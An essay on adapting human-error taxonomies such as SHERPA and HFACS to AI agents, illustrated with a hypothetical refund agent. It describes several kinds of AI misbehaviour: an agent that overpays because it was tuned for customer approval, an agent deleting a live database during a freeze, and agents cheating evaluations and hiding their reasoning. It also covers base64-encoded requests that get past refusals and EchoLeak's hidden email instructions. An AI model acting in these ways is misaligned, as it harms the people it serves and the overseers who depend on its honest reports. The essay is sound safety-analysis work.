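# Assessing risk from autonomous and AI agents: human error taxonomies and the broken-links approach

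## What human error taxonomies are, and why AI agents put them in question

A human error taxonomy is a fixed list of the ways a person's actions or thinking can go wrong. Safety analysts in aviation, rail, medicine, nuclear power and other industries have used such lists for decades to predict failures and to classify them after an accident. The lists are based on research on people, but more and more work is now done by AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with limited human direction. It is unclear whether analysts can still use a list of human errors to find the dangers in a task when software carries it out. Some researchers would replace the list with a map of the whole job that shows where information can fail to get through.

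### Hazard, risk and the two uses of an error list

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a wet floor or a low bridge. The risk it poses depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Stanton and Harvey, in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, describe how the UK's Military Aviation Authority combines the two in a grid, with severity running from minor to catastrophic and likelihood from improbable to frequent. Risk assessment means finding what could go wrong, grading it on those scales and deciding what to do about it.

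Assessors can grade a failure only after someone has thought of it. Stanton and Harvey complain that the Authority recommends a mixture of methods for finding all credible risks but gives assessors no way of knowing when they have found them all. An error taxonomy partly solves this problem. The analyst checks each step of the task against every error type on the list, so the result depends less on what happens to come to mind, though the analysis can still miss errors that the list doesn't include.

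Predicting a failure differs from explaining one afterwards, even when analysts use the same categories for both. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of some sixty years of research on human error, separates prospective methods from retrospective ones. A prospective method such as SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach) starts from a description of a task, while a retrospective one such as HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) starts from an accident. The accident investigator has an outcome, documents and often witnesses, but is prone to hindsight, because someone who knows the outcome tends to see a straight line of causes leading to it. An analyst predicting failures has no known outcome to mislead them, but has much less evidence and may overlook a failure without anyone noticing until it occurs.

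### How "human error" became a scientific category

In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis joined the US Army Air Force's medical laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio. B-17 bombers kept crashing on landing, although the aircraft worked as designed and the pilots were well trained. Walsh (2022) recounts in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* that Chapanis noticed the levers for the wing flaps and the landing gear were side by side, looked nearly the same, and were used one after the other. Under the strain of landing, pilots pulled up the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Pilots of the C-47, whose controls were further apart and worked differently, did not make this mistake. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever, and the confusion almost disappeared.

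In 1947, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones classified 460 errors that pilots had made in operating controls, such as moving the wrong control, adjusting one badly, forgetting one or being unable to reach one. They put "pilot error" in quotation marks because they thought that the design and placement of equipment led directly to a great many accidents. Their companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), sorted 270 misreadings of instruments into nine categories. Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet accounted for 13% of them. Another 17% were reversals, in which a pilot read an instrument the wrong way round and then made the problem worse by trying to correct it. Pilots of every level of experience made these errors, and Fitts and Jones concluded that better instruments should eliminate most of them.

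Pilots gave their accounts anonymously, in interviews and in writing, so the counts reflect what they remembered and chose to tell, which may differ from how often each error happened in the air. Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989), in *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, put similar questions to people about driving cars and using computers. The categories for control errors carried over well, and those for reading instruments less well. A list drawn up for one kind of work can thus serve for another, though humans made the errors in all three settings.

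After the war, psychologists borrowed ideas from computing and began to sort errors by what had gone wrong inside the person. Read and colleagues cite a 1962 scheme by Payne and Altman as an early example. It separated errors of perception ("input"), processing ("mediation") and physical response ("output"). Donald Norman went further in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) and tried to derive the categories from a theory of how people act. He examined about 1,000 incidents, including 200 from his own collection and some from Fitts and Jones. In his theory, units of memory called schemas control the familiar parts of an action with little need for attention. Norman gives the example of driving to the fish shop, which is off his usual route home. If the schema for the turning is not active enough when he reaches it, he follows the more practised route and arrives home without any fish.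 Norman thought that sorting errors only by outward behaviour, such as omissions or substitutions, did not help explain why they happened.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Most safety training still teaches the scheme of the British psychologist James Reason, whose book *Human Error* appeared in 1990. Reason tied error to intention. Under his working definition, which the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, an error occurs when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its goal for reasons other than chance, so there can be no error without a plan. In a later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by whether the person's actions went as planned and, if they did, whether the plan was adequate.

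A slip is an action that does not go as planned, such as switching on the kettle instead of the toaster. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to post a letter. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. For example, a traveller catches the train she meant to catch, but it does not stop at her station. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a violation as "a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure", such as a driver who is late for work knowingly doing 40 in a 30 zone. Most people who commit violations do not intend harm, although Reason's 1990 scheme also included sabotage.

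Reason built on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour follows well-learned patterns with hardly any conscious control, and slips and lapses occur at this level. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored "if this, then that" rule. A doctor who takes a child's fever for flu during an epidemic, and so misses meningitis, has misapplied a normally good rule. In knowledge-based behaviour, no stored rule fits, so the person has to reason from what they understand. Mistakes can occur at both the rule-based and knowledge-based levels.

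The four types mix what an observer can see with what went on in someone's head, and analysts often need to keep the two apart. An error mode is the outward form of a failure, such as "check omitted", whatever its cause. An error mechanism is the inner cause that the analyst assigns to the failure, such as a lapse of memory. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) compares two influential taxonomies, Erik Hollnagel's from 1993, which lists visible departures from a plan, such as an action done too early, done too late, left out or repeated, and Reason's, which lists causes.

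The same error mode can have several mechanisms. In his chapter, Reason traces a skipped step to any of four stages: the person never planned it, forgot the intention, dropped the step while carrying out the sequence, or failed to notice its absence when checking. He argues that omissions are the most common errors because they can arise in so many ways. Only 11 of Fitts and Jones's 270 misreadings were forgotten checks, but pilots are unlikely to recall in an interview a check they forgot to make. The mechanism matters in practice because a reminder helps someone who forgot a step but not someone who never thought it necessary.

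A list of error types can predict errors only if errors keep taking the same forms, and Reason argues that they do. He illustrates this with a children's game in which people are asked which tree grows from an acorn, what noise a frog makes, what another name for a cape is, and then what they call the white of an egg. Most will answer "yolk". When people are inattentive or lack knowledge, they fall back on whatever response is frequent and familiar in the setting. An analyst who knows the setting and the habits of the people in it can often guess which wrong action they will take.

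### What changes when the actor is software

Human error is also one of the standard arguments for automation, on the reasoning that removing the person removes the error. Read and colleagues report that sources across the safety-critical industries attribute between 50% and 90% of accidents to human failure, and that a US road safety agency attributes 94% of crashes to the driver. But accidents have continued in automated systems, and Read and colleagues add that automation has contributed to some of them, so someone still has to predict what errors the person's replacement will make.

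The mechanisms in existing error taxonomies fit AI agents badly. By Reason's estimate, about 40% of absent-minded slips are "strong habit intrusions", in which attention strays and a familiar routine takes over. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route that he normally drove with a single-decker, and the top deck struck a railway bridge, killing six people. That explanation relies on a practised routine and a wandering mind, but an AI agent does not get tired or worry about home. Its "memory" consists of the text that its tools give it and whatever its training left behind. A clerk is trained by learning a shop's rules and practising them, whereas developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until its output scores well on some measure. Bolton notes that slips are the relevant category where a clear model of the task exists, assuming that the operator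 is properly trained and practised in it, but analysts cannot take that for granted with an AI agent.

Describing an error mode requires fewer assumptions about the actor than describing an error mechanism. Software can leave out a check, repeat a payment or act too early, whatever the reason. A list of modes might therefore still be useful even if the list of mechanisms is not. AI agents may also fail in ways that appear on neither list, or their failures may lack the regularity that makes people predictable.

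A separate doubt about these taxonomies predates AI agents and applies to people too. Read and colleagues argue that accidents emerge from interactions within a work system (the people, machines and organisations that do a job together, often called a sociotechnical system), so even a detailed understanding of one person's error cannot explain them. None of the human error methods they reviewed took the whole system as its unit of analysis. Read and colleagues would still use some of these methods to predict problems in a design, provided the analyst considers the wider system. Stanton and Harvey depart further from these methods by treating incidents as failures to pass information between agents and between tasks.

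### The refund agent

For example, a shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent works with the customer, a database of the shop's policies, a payment system, and a human supervisor who is responsible for its decisions. When a customer writes to ask for a refund, the agent finds out when they bought the item, compares its age with the limit in the refund policy, and then either refuses the claim or instructs the payment system to pay.

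In case A, the shop has cut the refund limit from 60 days to 30, but the change never reaches the agent. A customer asks for a refund on a coat bought 45 days ago. The agent applies the 60-day limit and issues the refund. Its reasoning was sound given the information it had.

In case B, the agent has every fact, including the new 30-day limit and the age of the coat, but it pays the refund anyway. Its developers had tuned it using customer satisfaction as the measure of a good answer, and customers are more satisfied with a refund than with a refusal.

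In both cases, the payment system has paid out for a 45-day-old coat that the policy excludes. The shop's accounts look the same, and the error mode is the same, an ineligible claim paid. If a human clerk had done it, the supervisor could ask whether the clerk knew about the new limit, and the answer would help a lot in telling a mistake from a violation. With the agent, it is less clear what "knew" and "deliberate" mean, or whether the shop needs to settle that before it can prevent the next wrong payment. Either way, the remedies differ, because giving the agent the new limit would fix case A, but in case B the agent already has it.

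## Running an error taxonomy on an AI agent, step by step

To catch cases A and B in advance, the shop would have to analyse the refund task before giving it to the agent. SHERPA is a common method for analysing tasks that people do. Embrey introduced it in 1986 for nuclear power stations, petrochemical works and similar plants, and analysts have since used it on ticket machines, car radios and medical procedures. It originally named the psychological mechanism behind each error, but Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003), in *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, report that SHERPA's developers were removing that part, which leaves only a list of error modes.

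Lists like this are also used for industrial processes. Salmon and colleagues liken SHERPA to a human version of the hazard and operability study, which the chemical company ICI developed in the late 1960s. In such a study, a team applies words such as "not done", "more than" and "later than" to each step of an industrial process.

### SHERPA's procedure

The analyst begins with a hierarchical task analysis, which divides the overall goal into smaller goals and then into single operations, and includes a plan that gives their order. The analyst has to judge how finely to divide the task. Lavelle, White and colleagues (2020), in *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, studied how three doctors working together insert a breathing tube through a patient's neck. They stopped at 395 steps, when more detail would add nothing substantial.

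The analyst then assigns each operation to one of five behaviour types. Each type has its own error modes, 24 across all five, and an expert in the work judges which of them are credible for that operation.

| Behaviour type | Example | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pressing a button | Too long or too short; mistimed; in the wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right operation on wrong object; wrong operation on right object; omitted; incomplete; wrong operation on wrong object |
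| Checking | Making a procedural check | Omitted; incomplete; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; mistimed; wrong check on wrong object |
| Retrieval | Getting information from a screen or manual | Information not obtained; wrong information obtained; retrieval incomplete |
| Information communication | Talking to another party | Information not communicated; wrong information communicated; communication incomplete |
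| Selection | Choosing one alternative over another | Selection omitted; wrong selection made |

For each credible error, the analyst describes the form it would take and its consequence. They then record the later step at which someone could correct the error, or "none" if there isn't one. They rate its likelihood as low if it has never been known to occur, medium if it has occurred before and high if it occurs often. They also mark the error as critical if it would lead to a serious incident, having defined beforehand what counts as one. Finally, they propose remedies, which usually involve equipment, training, procedures or the organisation.

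Salmon and colleagues illustrate this with an analysis of setting a video recorder to tape a programme. One step is to check the recorder's clock. If the user skips this check, no later step would reveal that the clock is wrong. The analysts rated this error unlikely but critical, and proposed a clock that sets itself by radio. Salmon and colleagues point out that such an analysis improves the existing design but does not lead to a radically different one, such as a recorder that needs no programming.

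Other analysts have changed the scales. Lavelle and colleagues used four bands of probability, from below 1 in 1,000 to above 1 in 50, and multiplied the probability score by a severity score. Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022), in *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, graded severity as low, medium or high. They observed three English pharmacies for 12 hours to draw up the task analysis, then worked through it with seven experienced pharmacists. The group identified 88 potential errors, including 19 omitted checks, and proposed 35 remedies. Ashour and colleagues rated only five of the remedies as strong, on a scale where remedies rate higher the less they depend on human behaviour.

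### The refund task in SHERPA's terms

The refund task has six operations. The agent finds the purchase date, finds the refund limit, compares the two, decides whether to pay, instructs the payment system if the answer is yes, and tells the customer the outcome. The table gives one credible error for each operation, though a full analysis would have several. The ratings are invented for a shop that has run the agent for a few months, has seen it confuse two orders and overpay once or twice, and counts any payment that breaks its policy as a serious incident.

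| Operation and type | Error mode | Form it takes | Consequence | Recovery | Likelihood | Critical | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find purchase date (retrieval) | Wrong information obtained | Agent reads the date of another order by the same customer | Agent works from the wrong age and may pay an ineligible claim | None | Medium | Yes | Search by order number |
| 2. Find refund limit (retrieval) | Wrong information obtained | Agent uses 60 days after the shop has cut the limit to 30 | Shop pays an ineligible claim | None | Low | Yes | Read the limit from the current policy for every claim |
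| 3. Compare age with limit (checking) | Check omitted | Agent goes straight to a decision | Shop may pay an ineligible claim | None | Low | Yes | Payment system demands the age and the limit with each instruction |
| 4. Decide whether to pay (selection) | Wrong selection made | Agent decides to pay although the item is too old | Shop pays an ineligible claim | None | Low | Yes | Payment system rejects items over the limit |
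| 5. Instruct payment system (action) | Too much | Agent refunds the whole order instead of the coat | Shop overpays | None | Medium | Yes | Cap the payment at the item's price |
| 6. Tell customer (information communication) | Wrong information communicated | Agent writes that it has refused a claim it has paid | Customer is confused | Customer writes back | Low | No | Draw up the message from the payment record |

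Case A is in row 2 and case B is in row 4, so a shop that had done this analysis would have listed both failures before either happened. It would also have seen "none" under recovery in five of the six rows. The supervisor is responsible for the agent's decisions but has no step for reviewing them. The analysis does not depend on whether the agent can forget or intend anything.

Both rows depend on someone judging the error credible. An expert who thinks that software always follows its instructions would strike out row 4. The likelihood ratings are also unreliable, because an error that has never been known to occur is rated "low", and that would include every error a newly installed agent could make. The shop could get better figures than memory provides by running thousands of old claims through the agent and counting its errors, using bands like those of Lavelle and colleagues. But if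 the tests took their limit from the same out-of-date record as the agent, case A would pass every test.

The table doesn't show how the agent came to have the wrong limit. Someone at the shop had changed the policy, but nobody told the agent. This failure falls outside the six operations because the task analysis starts when the customer writes in. If the analyst had included a step for telling the agent about policy changes, the error mode "information not communicated" would have identified case A. SHERPA can therefore find this kind of failure if the analyst defines the task broadly enough.

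A wider boundary would help less in case B, which happened because the developers used customer satisfaction as a measure. The label "wrong selection made" doesn't indicate this cause. An analyst who predicts that a clerk will make this error can at least guess at reasons, such as an angry customer or a wish to be kind. The remedy in row 4 works whatever the reason. But if the payment system took its limit from the same stale record as the agent, it would stop case B and let case A through.

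The analyst may again make assumptions about people when looking for remedies. The pharmacists told Ashour and colleagues that distractions and interruptions were the main reason for omitting an action. Their remedies included fewer interruptions, posters and enforced breaks, none of which would help an AI agent. They also suggested scanning bar codes to check medicines, which would work for a person or an agent. "Training" is ambiguous too, because for a clerk it means a course, and for the agent it means another round of the process that produced case B.

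Some error modes fit an AI agent better than others. "Misaligned" and "in the wrong direction" describe physical use of controls, so an analyst can skip them for software that only sends and receives data. The behaviour types also overlap, since instructing the payment system could count as communication instead of action. The earlier video recorder analysis has the same problem: it treats pressing the channel button as an action but setting the start time as communication. The choice determines which errors the analyst considers, since "too much", for example, applies only to actions.

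SHERPA has no separate error mode for repeating an action, though a duplicate refund is an obvious software error. Salmon and colleagues describe a related list for aircraft flight decks, the Human Error Template, which does include "task repeated". A bigger gap is that SHERPA attaches every error to a planned operation. If the agent did something unplanned, such as offering a refund to everyone who had bought the coat, the table would have no row for it.

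### HFACS and the levels above the error

The shop could use HFACS to investigate a wrong refund. Shappell and Wiegmann built the original framework from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from other military and civilian organisations (*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, 2000). They adopted Reason's view that an accident is the end of a chain of failures, many of which went unnoticed in the organisation for some time. HFACS sorts these failures into four levels.

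The bottom level is unsafe acts, which are either errors or violations. Errors can be skill-based, such as omitting a checklist item, or errors of decision or perception. Violations are routine if they are habitual and the organisation tolerates them, and exceptional if they are isolated. The second level is preconditions for unsafe acts. These include the crew's mental and physical condition, limits of ability, poor coordination and unfitness for duty. The third level is unsafe supervision, which includes inadequate guidance, badly planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, and supervisors breaking the rules themselves. The top level is organisational influences, which are the organisation's resource management, working atmosphere and procedures.

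The second level would need the most rewording for software. Shappell and Wiegmann's examples include fatigue, a head cold, arrogance, breaking the rules on rest and alcohol, and running ten miles before a flight. Some of the level's categories would still apply with new examples. "Physical/mental limitations" applies when a mission demands more than the pilot can handle, and a document too long for an AI model to process is a similar case. Poor crew coordination could cover several agents that fail to share information.

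The level of unsafe acts would also need some work. Shappell and Wiegmann borrow the idea of skill-based behaviour, which presupposes a conscious mind, and link perceptual errors to visual illusions and the sense of balance. They define violations as "willful disregard" of the rules, so it is unclear whether case B is one. But the distinction between routine and exceptional violations is useful even if we know nothing about the agent's will. They tell investigators who find a routine violation to look for the people in authority who are not enforcing the rule, which is good advice for the shop if the agent pays every claim over the limit.

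The two upper levels mostly concern people and can stay largely unchanged. In case A, an investigator could record a breakdown in communication between managers and the people who run the agent. In case B, the incentive could fall under organisational influences, where HFACS lists incentive systems, because tuning an agent to please customers resembles paying a clerk by customer ratings. But the developer, a different company, set this incentive. Shappell and Wiegmann wrote about organisations that train and supervise their own pilots, and they mention suppliers' faults mainly as poor equipment the organisation has bought. Investigators of AI agents would probably need another level for the developer.

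### Adapting human categories to AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) counts the developer's choices among the causes of an incident. It cites HFACS as a model and likewise traces an incident back along a chain of causes, divided into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built the agent and include the training data, the feedback and learning methods, the standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", the ordinary code that connects the AI model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as a vague request, a broken tool or false information. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident and arise from the other two.

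For the cognitive errors, Ezell and colleagues borrowed four functions from a 2017 work on human reliability by Xing and colleagues. The agent may fail in observation (it does not take something in), understanding (it misses what the information means for the task), decision-making (it chooses badly among possible actions) or action execution (it carries out its choice badly). Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with an AI assistant that is adding payments through the payment company Stripe to a web application:

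- In an observation failure, the assistant overlooks an endpoint that the code already has (an address at which the application receives requests) and plans to build a duplicate.
- In an understanding failure, it misunderstands what a subscription involves, and so does not realise that it must write code to bill customers automatically each period.
- In a decision-making failure, it makes its own form for card details, although Stripe supplies ready-made ones that carry less risk.
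- In an action execution failure, it does not add proper error handling as it writes the code.

Ezell and colleagues say that these categories describe observable flaws in output or behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind. But assigning a flaw to a category often requires inferring its cause. If the finished application does not bill subscribers, the assistant may have misunderstood subscriptions, missed that part of the request, or left the code unfinished. The trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote and did, can help decide between these explanations. It may include the agent's written reasoning, though Ezell and colleagues warn that this does not always match the process that produced the action. They treat the categories as a source of hypotheses to test against the records. People disagree about whether human functions belong in such a list at all.

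Their framework separates the refund agent's two cases better than SHERPA or HFACS does. Its list of contextual factors includes outdated information, which is case A, and the agent need not have made any cognitive error. Case B matches a system factor on the list almost word for word: feedback that sets an undesirable proxy for the real goal, such as maximising human approval. It would also count as a decision-making error, because the agent prioritised the wrong goal. The shop could tell which case it had from the trace, which would show a 60-day limit in one and a 30-day limit in the other.

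The shop would have more trouble confirming the cause of case B, because the developer has the evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of training data, feedback and changes to each version, and give them to investigators on request. Even the developer may not find the cause easily. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later suggested that the cause may have been a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one meant to make better use of user feedback.

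Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for incidents that have already happened, and they also apply it to EchoLeak, a security flaw in a Microsoft assistant. They note that it can also identify contributing factors in hazards, so an analyst could use its lists as prompts before an agent goes into service. But they give no procedure for this, and they acknowledge that the lists are incomplete and that the science of how AI agents process information is still young.

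Human Reliability Associates offers an extension of SHERPA for use before deployment. In the consultancy's blog post *AI Agents and Human Performance*, its consultant Dominic Furniss argues that SHERPA has always allowed for non-human actors and that analysts need only extend it. Furniss acknowledges drafting the post with the help of the AI model Claude. The consultancy sells SHERPA analyses, so it gains if clients believe the method works for AI, and the post closes by inviting readers to get in touch.

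The main change is to the task analysis, which now gives the AI system its own steps. Furniss's example begins as a job with three steps: an operator checks a reading, an operator adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. Adding an AI system increases this to seven. The AI system monitors the reading and alerts the operator, who reviews its recommendation and then confirms or overrides it. The AI system makes the adjustment, the operator monitors the result, and the supervisor reviews the log. An analysis of this kind for the refund agent would have to specify when the supervisor looks at the agent's decisions, so it would probably expose the missing step.

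Human Reliability then adds three groups of failures to look for. Some occur in the AI system itself, such as invented information, miscalculation and bias from its training. Others arise between people and the AI, as when operators trust it too much, lose their skills or fail to take over in time. The rest come from the overall design, such as a system that matches the written procedures but not how people actually work. The post also lists conditions that make failures more likely, such as a system that rarely needs a human response. For example, a supervisor who has seen months of correct refunds may have stopped reading the log by the time case A arrives.

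These additions are sensible, but the list of AI failures mixes error modes with causes. It puts "miscalculation", which an observer can see in the output, alongside "training bias", which explains how a fault arose. Furniss also does not tie the new failures to SHERPA's five behaviour types, so an analyst has no rule for deciding which failures to consider at each step. The post calls the methodology "ready", but supports this only with examples, not with a completed analysis or test.

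### Taxonomies written for machines

Automation researchers have drawn up their own taxonomies, some also based on ideas about human behaviour. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) applies Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour to machines. An autopilot that continuously steers an aircraft is at the skill level. The paper's example of the rule level is MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX that was involved in two crashes. MCAS pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds when three conditions held: a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It repeated this for as long as all three held.

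In the crashes, the sensor gave a false reading. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person with the same data would have noticed that the aircraft was climbing and gaining speed normally, and concluded that the sensor was broken. They left this level of reasoning, called knowledge-based, out of their scheme because they thought no existing automation was capable of it. They were writing about aircraft and cars, and the omission would not suit current AI agents, which plan for cases that no programmer wrote a rule for.

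From this model, van Paassen and colleagues derive four classes of failure. Basic failures are faults in the hardware, such as a broken sensor. In a design failure, the machine works as designed, but its designers gave it a different goal from the user's or did not foresee the conditions it would meet. Coordination failures occur when people cannot see, understand or control what the automation is doing, for instance because it works from different information. In a systemic failure, several automated functions and their surroundings interact badly, as when one bad sensor sets off many alarms at once. Case B is a design failure. Case A is closest to a coordination failure, because the managers used one limit and the agent used another.

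Van Paassen and colleagues wrote partly in response to a taxonomy that Skraaning and Jamieson published in 2023. They describe it as having three categories of automation failure: isolated faults in components, faults in how automated parts work together, and failures between people and automation. A fourth category covers human and organisational slips. They say it sorts failures by visible symptoms, to help in designing training scenarios, whereas their own classes sort failures by mechanism and are meant to help designers too. This is much like the distinction between error modes and error mechanisms, except that the mechanisms here are engineering faults. Case B seems hard to place by symptoms, because no component is broken and the agent has all the information it needs.

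In *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024) used reports of 262 robot accidents to draw up separate lists of human and robot errors. The human errors are failures to follow procedure, intrusions into the robot's area, mistakes in operating it, and poor awareness of what it is doing. The robot errors are system failures, missing or failed safeguards, unexpected movements or stops, and design flaws. Guo and colleagues matched the human errors, but not the robot errors, to Rasmussen's levels. They counted a fault in the machine, such as the lack of a protective stop, as a robot error if it made the robot depart from international safety standards.

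This way, an investigator needs only the standard and a record of what happened, and doesn't have to know what goes on inside the machine. The most common combination in the reports was a worker who had not properly shut off the power and a robot that could not detect people and stop. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the reports contained nothing about supervision or management, and that all robot errors can be attributed to design and management. Similarly, the shop could define an agent error as any departure from its written refund policy. This definition would be easy to apply, but it would put cases A and B in the same category, so the shop would still have to find out which one it had.

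At the engineering company Synoptix, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, work in a way that resembles SHERPA. Their analyst draws a diagram of the activities of the person and the machine, picks out each point where one passes something to the other, and applies a general list of failures to it. When the machine is the one giving information, six properties of its output are at issue:

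- accuracy, or how often the output is acceptable;
- bias, or whether the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern;
- variability, or how much the output differs when the input is the same;
- stability, or how much it changes when the input changes slightly;
- uncertainty, or how the system handles doubtful inputs and reports its own confidence;
- robustness, or how well it copes at the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

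Larwood and colleagues try this on an imaginary AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. One failure is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. They trace it back to two possible causes, unusual data and a sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in input. They also trace it forward to its effects on the controller, who after a few such recommendations may ignore the system altogether or accept its advice without understanding it.

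A row in a SHERPA table describes a single event, but most of these six properties show only over many outputs. This is workable for software because developers can run it repeatedly on the same input. The shop can learn little about bias from one refund for an old coat, but a hundred claims in which most of the errors favour the customer would point to case B. None of the six properties covers out-of-date input, so an analyst using the list could miss case A. Larwood and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and suggest that analysts add other properties.

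The most recent of these taxonomies comes from records of AI agents in use. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) grouped 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 failure modes. To test whether the list was complete, they sampled 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing modes.

Wang and colleagues classify failures by what happened between the agent and the people around it, whereas human factors research, they note, locates failure in the structure of a person's action. They divide their 12 failure modes by whether the trouble arose during the interaction, when something had gone wrong, or over time. They put two groups of incidents in separate modes when the groups differed in what the user could have done about them. One mode, "boundary violation", covers agents that go beyond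 what users understood they had delegated. It would include the unplanned actions that have no row in a SHERPA table. For example, in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes.

For the refund agent, this kind of classification would shift attention to whether the supervisor could have foreseen the payment, stopped it or recovered the money. Public reports rarely include these details. Wang and colleagues found so little information about how each agent was set up that they could grade its autonomy only as low or high.

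## The argument over whether human categories fit automated agents

Analysts who adapt SHERPA or HFACS for AI agents assume that a list of error types is the right tool and only needs different entries. There are four reasons to doubt this, some of which apply equally to lists written for machines. The categories may describe mental processes that software lacks. An action may count as an error only if it departs from a rule or an intention. Likelihood ratings may depend on performance being steadier than an AI model's. And if accidents come from interactions, studying any one actor, whether a person or a program, may be wrong.

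### Categories that name human mechanisms

An analyst who labels an AI agent's skipped check a "lapse" is attributing it to a failure of memory, which nobody has shown to exist in the software. The label also implies predictions that may be false for the agent, such as that interruptions will make the skipped check more likely and that a reminder will help.

The history of the field complicates this objection. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that researchers took their vocabulary for people from engineers' descriptions of machines, a step that seemed natural, especially once digital computers existed. On this account, an analyst who sorts an AI agent's failures into input, processing and output is using the words as engineers first did. But terms this broad are of little use for prediction. Reason's categories are useful because of psychologists' findings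 about people, such as the pull of a familiar routine, and using the same words for an AI agent does not make those findings apply to it.

The usual reply is to keep the error modes and drop the error mechanisms. Hollnagel called the outward form of an error its "phenotype" and the cause its "genotype". His 1993 list, as Bolton sets it out, has nine basic phenotypes, each detectable from a single action. An action may start too early or too late, finish too early or too late, be missing, or repeat the one before. The person may also jump ahead to a later action, jump back to an earlier one, or do something that was never in the plan. Larger patterns combine these, so swapping two neighbouring steps is a skip followed by a jump back.

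None of this requires the actor to have a mind. Hollnagel originally intended the phenotypes for systems that detect errors as they happen, and an AI agent's trace suits that purpose well. The shop could write a program that compares each trace with the six planned operations of the refund task. It would flag a second payment as a repetition and an offer of refunds to everyone who had bought the coat as an unplanned action, and SHERPA has no entry for either.

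Cases A and B are harder to catch this way because the agent performs all six operations in the right order and only the content of its decision is wrong. Bolton's own taxonomy comes closer to catching them. It relies on a task model in which each activity has conditions for starting, repeating and finishing, and it classifies an error by where behaviour departs from those conditions. The shop's model could state that payment may start only if the coat's age is within the limit. In case B, payment starts although this condition is false, so the analyst can see where the agent departed from the task and which two facts the condition depends on.

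However, Bolton's taxonomy explains behaviour as well as describing it. To connect Hollnagel's outward forms with Reason's slips, it attributes each departure to information that the person failed to attend to properly. It also leaves out the mistakes of people who do not know how to do the task. In case B, nothing suggests that the agent overlooked the limit or the age of the coat. An analyst could keep Bolton's account of where the departure happened and drop the explanation based on attention.

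Another explanation would then have to take its place, and Ezell and colleagues, who explicitly do not attribute human-like mental states to AI systems, suggest what it might look like. Some AI systems will comply with a malicious request they would normally refuse if the user writes it in base64, an encoding that represents text as letters, digits and symbols. Ezell and colleagues class this as an understanding failure. They relate it to other cases in which a model can handle a task in one form but not in an equivalent form, such as in English but not in another language. Analysts can use this pattern, which comes from tests on AI systems rather than from psychology, to predict errors. A human clerk would be unlikely to approve a claim written in base64, because they would be unable to read it.

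The objection therefore holds against categories that name a human mechanism, such as memory lapses or the perceptual errors in HFACS, but not against lists of error modes. Showing that the software has a weakness similar to the human one would answer the objection.

### What an agent's error departs from

Terms like "omitted" and "wrong" make sense only in relation to some standard. Read and colleagues note that researchers often define an error as a departure from a good process. That definition leaves open which standard applies and how to allow for what the person knew at the time. People also often depart from the expected process without causing harm, and sometimes get better results.

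Hollnagel and Dekker describe anaesthetic teams in heart surgery who had to use a new patient-monitoring system. Before each procedure, staff plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, reset the sensors and rearranged the display, because otherwise they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so regularly that they called the result the "normal" screen. An analyst who counted any departure from the system's design as an error would have found one in every operation.

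Whether the refund agent made an error also depends on the standard used. In case A, it departs from the shop's policy but acts correctly on the information it has. In case B, it departs from both the policy and its information, but does what its training rewarded. Reason defines an error as a plan that fails to achieve its goal. If the agent's goal in case B was to satisfy the customer, its plan worked and it made no error. Its action might still be a violation, but only if it broke the policy deliberately.

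The trace could help to settle this. Suppose the agent had written that the coat was too old but the customer was upset. That would be close to a confession from a clerk, but it is weaker evidence from an agent, because the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the payment. Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests. The same research found that heavily penalising such reasoning in training can lead models to hide what they are doing.

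The trace is often not public. In the EchoLeak flaw, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from what Microsoft and the researchers published whether the assistant failed to recognise that the instructions came from an attacker, or recognised this and complied anyway. In Reason's terms, the first would be a mistake and the second closer to a violation.

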